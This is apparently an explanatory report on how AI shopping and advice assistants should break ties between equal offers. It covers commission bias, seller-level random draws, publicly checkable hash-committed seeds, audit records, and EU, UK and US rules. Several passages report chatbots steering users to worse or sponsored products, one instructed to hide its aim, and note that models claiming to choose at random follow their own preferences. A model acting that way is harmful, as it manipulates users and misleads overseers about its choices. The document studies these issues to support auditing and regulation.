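A fixed neutral criterion, such as the shorter distance from warehouse to user, is easy to explain and gives the same answer every time. Anyone can check it from a single order. But if Shop B's warehouse is nearer to most users, Shop B gets most of the tied orders even though those users gain nothing from the shorter distance. Sellers will also adapt to the criterion. Alphabetical order would reward a shop for renaming itself "AAA Audio", while a rule that picked the lower price, even by a cent, would reward it for cutting its price, which helps users. More subtly, the deployer can work out who would win under each criterion before choosing one. If Shop A is the older business, "longest established" sounds neutral but gives Shop A every tied order.

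The deployer can also favour Shop A and disclose it. The eCFR's *Minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays* requires a notice of the bias above biased lists of flights. For earbuds, the approval screen could read, "These offers are equal. We chose Shop A because it pays us €5." The deployer keeps its extra €750,000, and the user learns why Shop A was chosen. However, Shop B still loses 150,000 orders, and the deployer still earns more by calling more offers equal.

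### Why a draw should pick sellers, not listings

Suppose Shop A posts the same earbuds three times under slightly different titles and Shop B posts them once. If the assistant picks one of the four listings at random, it picks Shop A 75% of the time. Over 300,000 ties, Shop A makes 75,000 more sales than it would with an even split between the shops. At a profit of €10 a sale before commission, the two extra listings earn Shop A an extra €750,000.

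Shop B can respond by posting duplicates too. If both shops post 50 listings, each again has a 50% chance of being picked, and the site's users have to sort through 100 listings for the same product. If the AI instead draws a seller at random and then draws one of that seller's listings, posting duplicates doesn't improve a shop's chances.

| | Draw over four listings | Draw over sellers, then listings |
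|---|---|---|
| Each of Shop A's three listings | 25% | 16.7% |
| Shop A in total | 75% | 50% |
| Shop B | 25% | 50% |

Shop A's owner might then register three companies. The deployer can limit this by counting sellers by who ultimately receives the profit, which it could check using ownership records or the bank accounts it pays into. Three independent merchants on one marketplace would count as three sellers because they have different owners.

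For code-share flights, the assistant should draw a flight first and then one of the airlines that list it. If it drew between airlines instead, a flight listed by two of them would have twice the chance of a rival's flight with the same fare and times. In general, the first draw should be between the things that compete with each other, and somebody has to define those for each market before the draws begin.

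### When a random draw serves users badly

Picking at random for each choice separately can produce a poor combination, even when the options for each choice are equally good. If an AI picks between tied shops for each of five items, the user might get five parcels from five shops, each with its own returns policy. A coding agent that picks at random between Google and Amazon for each file could leave a programmer with half an application on each service. In both cases, the AI should make one random draw for the whole order or project.

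Users may also want consistent answers. If someone asks on Monday where to buy earbuds and gets a different answer on Tuesday, it looks like a mistake or a change in the offers. The deployer can prevent this by making the draw depend on the user's account number instead of the individual request. Each user then gets the same answer whenever the same two shops are tied, and each shop still gets about half the users. But a user assigned to a shop with slightly worse service will keep being sent there until the assistant learns that the offers weren't equal.

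Ties are harder to explain in an organisation that has to justify its spending. "The offers were equal and we drew lots" fully explains a tie, but a purchasing manager may also have to show an auditor that nobody chose the winner. Where the stakes are high, as with a large contract or a school place, people who lose a draw will want to see for themselves that it was honest, even if they accept that a lottery between equal claims is fair.

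Breaking ties at random can help show which option is better. If two plumbers look equal because each has few reviews, a fixed rule that sends every customer to the same one produces no information about the other. Random assignment creates two comparable groups of customers, so a difference in their complaints is good evidence about which plumber is better.

### A draw that outsiders can recompute

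A deployer can let outsiders check its random draws afterwards without letting anyone predict them. The method uses a *hash function*, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, here called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover a long random text from its fingerprint or find a second text with the same one.

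1. Before the day starts, the deployer generates a long random secret, called the seed, and publishes its fingerprint.
2. Each request receives the next number in a sequence as it arrives.
3. If the request ends in a tie, the software lists the tied sellers in a fixed order, such as by company registration number.
4. The software combines the seed with the query number and hashes the result, which it converts into a fraction between 0 and 1.
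5. It multiplies the fraction by the number of tied sellers, rounds down and adds one. The result is the winner's place in the list.
6. After the day ends, the deployer publishes the seed.
7. The auditor checks that the seed matches the fingerprint and recomputes every draw.

Suppose query 1,041 ends in a tie between Shop A, listed first, and Shop B, listed second. If the fraction is 0.62, then 0.62 × 2 = 1.24, which rounds down to 1. Adding 1 gives 2, so Shop B gets the order. Once the seed is public, anyone with the record of that query can repeat the calculation.

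The seed must stay secret during the day because a shop that knew the seed could work out which orders it would win and charge more for them. Publishing the fingerprint first stops the deployer from changing the seed after seeing the orders. Ordinary software should do the whole calculation and place the order, since language models that claim to pick at random often follow their own preferences.

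#### Ways to cheat the draw

A deployer could generate many seeds and publish the fingerprint of the one that suited it best. If it knew which 1,000 queries would be ties between the two shops, it could try a million seeds and find one that gives Shop A about 575 of those orders instead of 500. To prevent this, the draw can also use a public number that doesn't exist yet when the deployer publishes the fingerprint, such as that evening's national lottery result. The deployer then can't choose a seed to suit that number, and the shops still can't predict the draws without the seed.

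The deployer could also cancel a request that Shop B had won and run it again under a new query number. An auditor can look for missing or repeated numbers, and printing the query number on each user's receipt makes it harder for the deployer to fabricate an unbroken sequence later. If the deployer refuses to publish the seed for a particular day, the auditor should treat that day as a failed audit.

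### What an honest draw leaves open

The deployer still decides which sellers enter the draw. Suppose Shop A's price is equally likely to be anything from 50 cents below Shop B's to 50 cents above it. The deployer counts Shop A as tied when it charges up to 50 cents more than Shop B, but counts Shop B as tied only when it charges up to 10 cents more than Shop A.

In 40% of cases, Shop A is more than 10 cents cheaper and wins without a draw. In the other 60%, the two shops enter a fair draw and Shop A wins half. An auditor who recomputed every draw would find nothing wrong, but Shop A's total share is 40% + 30% = 70%, which is worth an extra €300,000 in commission on 300,000 orders.

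The deployer therefore has to fix the criteria, weights, rounding and tolerance before the queries arrive. It can commit to them as it does to the seed, by publishing a fingerprint of the file that contains them. For each query, it also has to log the scores and the tied set before the software computes the draw. Otherwise, it could see that Shop B had won and then find a reason to exclude it. If a language model produces the scores, the auditor can rerun the same version to check whether the logged scores are typical.

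A deployer can commit to an unfair rule, for example by choosing a weight of 0.4 on sound quality because it suits the deployer. An auditor with the weights and the logged data can check for this by recomputing a sample of orders under other reasonable weights, much as airlines could once recalculate a rival's display. If nearly every alternative moved orders from Shop A to Shop B, the deployer would need to explain why it chose the original weights.

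Some near-ties don't need a tolerance. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, propose a *dominance screen* for financial chatbots. If two products offer the same benefits but the second leaves the customer with less money whatever happens, the firm must not recommend the second without recording a reason specific to that customer. In the earbuds example, the screen would exclude Shop A whenever it charged 30 cents more on otherwise identical terms. The draw would then be needed only for exact ties and for offers that each had some advantage over the other.

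### What an audit record should hold

To check a single order from start to finish, an auditor needs the following:

- the query number, the time, and the versions of the model, the system prompt and the tie-break rule
- the user's criteria, in the form in which the assistant applied them
- every offer the assistant found, with its price and terms at that moment, and the reason for dropping any of them
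- each seller's ultimate owner
- the scores, the tolerance and the resulting tied set
- the draw, the winner and the order the assistant actually placed, with the reason for any difference, such as a failed payment
- the commission or other benefit the deployer would have received from each offer, including those it didn't choose.

The records should include the losing offers as well as the winning one. Greubel and colleagues likewise advise firms to record the alternatives they considered along with their recommendations. Payments should be kept in a separate ledger, which the auditor can match to the other records by query number. If payments were stored in the same database as the scores, the AI could read them there and be biased by them.

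#### Privacy

A list of purchases can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a religion. The auditor doesn't need to know who bought what, so the deployer can replace account details with random codes. The deployer can also publish only a fingerprint of each day's records and show the records themselves to an auditor bound by confidentiality. It must first add random characters to each record, or an outsider could guess a likely purchase, compute its fingerprint and check for a match.

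Auditors can also check a random sample of records. If 1% of tied orders broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one breach about 95% of the time. The deployer has to keep all the records until the auditor has chosen the sample, since it could otherwise delete those that show breaches. It can delete most of the records soon afterwards.

#### Trade secrets

Publishing a ranking formula can help competitors copy it and sellers manipulate it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) addressed both concerns in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) for Google's search engine. Google doesn't have to publish information that could let people manipulate results, or commercial information whose release might significantly harm its legitimate interests. Google also asked for an exemption for the proxy signals it uses in ranking scores. It must still send the CMA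 regular compliance reports.

There is less reason to keep the tie-break secret than the rest of a ranking. A seller gains nothing from knowing that the assistant chooses at random between tied sellers. The tolerance, which is how far apart two options can be and still count as tied, is more sensitive because a shop could raise its price to that limit. But shops can already find the limit by trying different prices, so publishing it would mainly inform users, who can't find it that way.

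### Which laws already give outsiders a view

Several laws require companies to explain their rankings or open their records. Most were written with lists of results in mind, so they are better suited to a chatbot that names shops than to an agent that compares shops out of the user's sight and buys from one.

| Law | Status | Chatbot that lists shops | Agent that compares unseen and buys |
|---|---|---|---|
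| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | Repeal proposed | Covered if it counts as a search engine or an intermediary for the shops | Doubtful without contracts with the shops |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 | ChatGPT's search function | Unclear |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Would be covered | Probably covered, but protection uncertain |
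| UK fair-ranking rule | Starts on 17 December 2026 | Only within Google Search | Only within Google Search, and only results shown to people |
| US rules on flights and investments | In force | Only in those industries | Depends on the industry |

#### European Union

The Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since 2020, requires online marketplaces and similar intermediaries to tell sellers the main parameters that determine ranking and why they matter more than others. Search engines must publish a similar description. If payment is among the main parameters, both must also explain how it can affect ranking. They don't have to reveal their algorithms, and a rare tie-break may again not count as a main parameter.

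An intermediary, for this purpose, has contracts with the businesses that sell through it. An agent that visits shops' public websites and has no agreement with any shop may fall outside the definition. If Shop A pays the agent a commission, there is a stronger argument that the agent is an intermediary, at least in relation to Shop A.

The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus package. ProMarket's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Commission considers much of the regulation redundant because of newer laws, but that the Digital Markets Act relies on it for some definitions. The EU's governments and Parliament were still negotiating the proposal in mid-June, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026).

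The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems. The Act also gives outsiders more access to the largest services, and on 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a very large search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service, pay for independent audits, publish a library of its ads and give researchers data.

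Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the chat function, which doesn't always search the web, could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The same argument might apply to OpenAI's purchasing agents if it offers them in the EU, but the question isn't settled even for chat.

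Researchers without special approval can request only data that is publicly accessible on the service, which excludes an individual's purchases. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study *systemic risks*, which include harm to media pluralism and consumer protection. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention a group already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A researcher could also use it to study how an assistant chooses between three sites that carry the same agency report. It would be harder to argue that an assistant's choice between earbuds poses a systemic risk, because consumers lose nothing when the options are exactly tied.

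Reimers and Waldfogel say this access would make their statistical tests for wider forms of bias easy to run. An auditor of exact ties would also need to request the tied sets and draws.

The newest proposal is the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's list of banned practices, which includes undisclosed payment for a higher rank. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a new ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, including small deployers without market power. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of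 worldwide turnover.

*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026) and *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) both present AI agents as one of the proposed act's subjects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, they list AI agents among the matters on which the level of protection still needs careful study. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force.

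#### United Kingdom

The UK rule comes closest to dealing with ties directly. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* bars Google from considering, when it ranks unpaid results, whether a website's owner advertises with it or has any other commercial arrangement with it. Google must also apply the same objective criteria to its own services as to equivalent ones. These rules have no exception for small effects, so Google would break them even if it let a payment decide only exact ties. Google may test new features for up to six months without meeting the second requirement, but it may not favour advertisers during those tests.

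The rule covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the CMA says it will also apply as Google builds more AI, such as agents, into search. It doesn't cover ChatGPT or paid results on Google. Since the rule concerns results shown to people, it's unclear whether it covers an agent that compares shops without showing the comparison.

Several businesses asked the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify, but it replied that the word was clear enough. A random draw is plainly non-discriminatory, but Google might be unsure whether it counts as objective. Complaints are also unlikely to uncover a biased tie-break. Google has to pass on feedback about a ranking change if at least 50 publishers object within 30 business days, and a tie-break that hurt one small shop would never draw that many objections.

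#### United States

The US rules closest to this problem each apply to a single industry. One requires the notice for biased flight displays. Another, Regulation Best Interest, covers investment recommendations, and a broker can't satisfy it through disclosure alone. As Greubel and colleagues explain, the SEC has said that recommending a more expensive product is not in a customer's best interest if everything else is equal. A broker's chatbot therefore couldn't use a tolerance to recommend the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds.

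EU investment law bars firms from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. If two funds cost exactly the same, neither rule, as they describe it, would stop a firm from choosing the one that pays the firm.

### Whether to disclose, separate or ban

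A deployer that takes commissions can disclose them, keep them away from the people and software that rank offers, or stop taking them. Disclosure is the cheapest option, but recent experiments give it only limited support.

Greubel and colleagues had participants choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%. The amount invested determined which fund was better, whatever the index did. Someone who paid in 60 units each period would lose only about 0.8% by choosing the worse fund.

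A chatbot then promoted one of the two funds, picked at random. Some participants heard only that it was an AI adviser. Others heard that it came from their bank and that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. A third group had a human adviser and knew that the adviser would also earn a bonus. Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
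|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Participants who knew about the bank's interest followed the chatbot just as readily as those who didn't. The experiment had about 300 people in each condition, so it can't rule out that disclosure protected up to about 9 in 100 of those steered towards the worse fund. Participants also didn't learn which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they knew the advice might be biased but not in which direction.

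*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of labelling promoted products. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot promoted those titles without saying so, 61.2% of participants picked one. When participants were warned beforehand and each sponsored title was labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but didn't otherwise promote them, 26.8% picked one.

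The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so the experiment is a fair comparison with ties. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After they learned which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Most people apparently didn't mind the sponsorship enough to give up their book for a dollar.

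The best evidence for disclosure comes from a study of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When participants also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and an order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

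This suggests that a deployer should disclose the instruction ("choose Shop A when offers are equal") and not just that it has a partner programme. But the labels in the book experiment were specific too, and people may guard their political views more carefully than their choice of novel. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that such disclosure depends on what the deployer reports, and they want it to be binding and open to audit.

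All three experiments measured whether disclosure makes people resist advice. In an exact tie, resisting the advice gains them nothing, because Shop B's offer is no better. A notice could still help users choose between assistants if they read it, but they have little occasion to read it when an agent buys on its own.

#### Keeping revenue away from the ranking

A deployer can instead have one team negotiate commissions and another compare offers, with neither able to see the other's data. The software needs the same separation, so that neither the model nor the program that prepares its list of offers receives commission data. This protects even users who would not read a notice, and an auditor can verify the separation from access logs.

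The people who approve updates are the weak point, because they can bring the favouritism back unintentionally if they choose versions by total revenue. They would have to judge updates by user outcomes, or by revenue figures that count every order as if it earned the same commission. Separation also doesn't remove a preference the model learned from the web. Adding a random draw deals with both problems, because the draw doesn't depend on the model's habits or the payments.

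#### Banning the payment or banning its use

A ban on commissions is easier to enforce than a ban on letting them decide ties, because an inspector can look for payments in a company's accounts without reconstructing any of the AI's choices. The German ban on payments for share orders shows that companies will look for ways around such a rule, but also that a cheap service can survive without the payments.

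Banning commissions altogether is a blunt measure, though. In the earbuds example, it costs the deployer €3.25 million, while banning only their use in ties costs €750,000. A deployer that publishes its rule, commits to its draws and opens its records to an auditor has a reasonable case for keeping the other €2.5 million. If a deployer won't do these things, a regulator has no practical way to separate the €750,000 from the rest.

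Neither ban would stop a deployer that owns Shop A from favouring it, because the deployer receives the shop's profit and doesn't need a commission. To prevent this, the deployer would have to use a tie-break rule that ignores who owns each shop.
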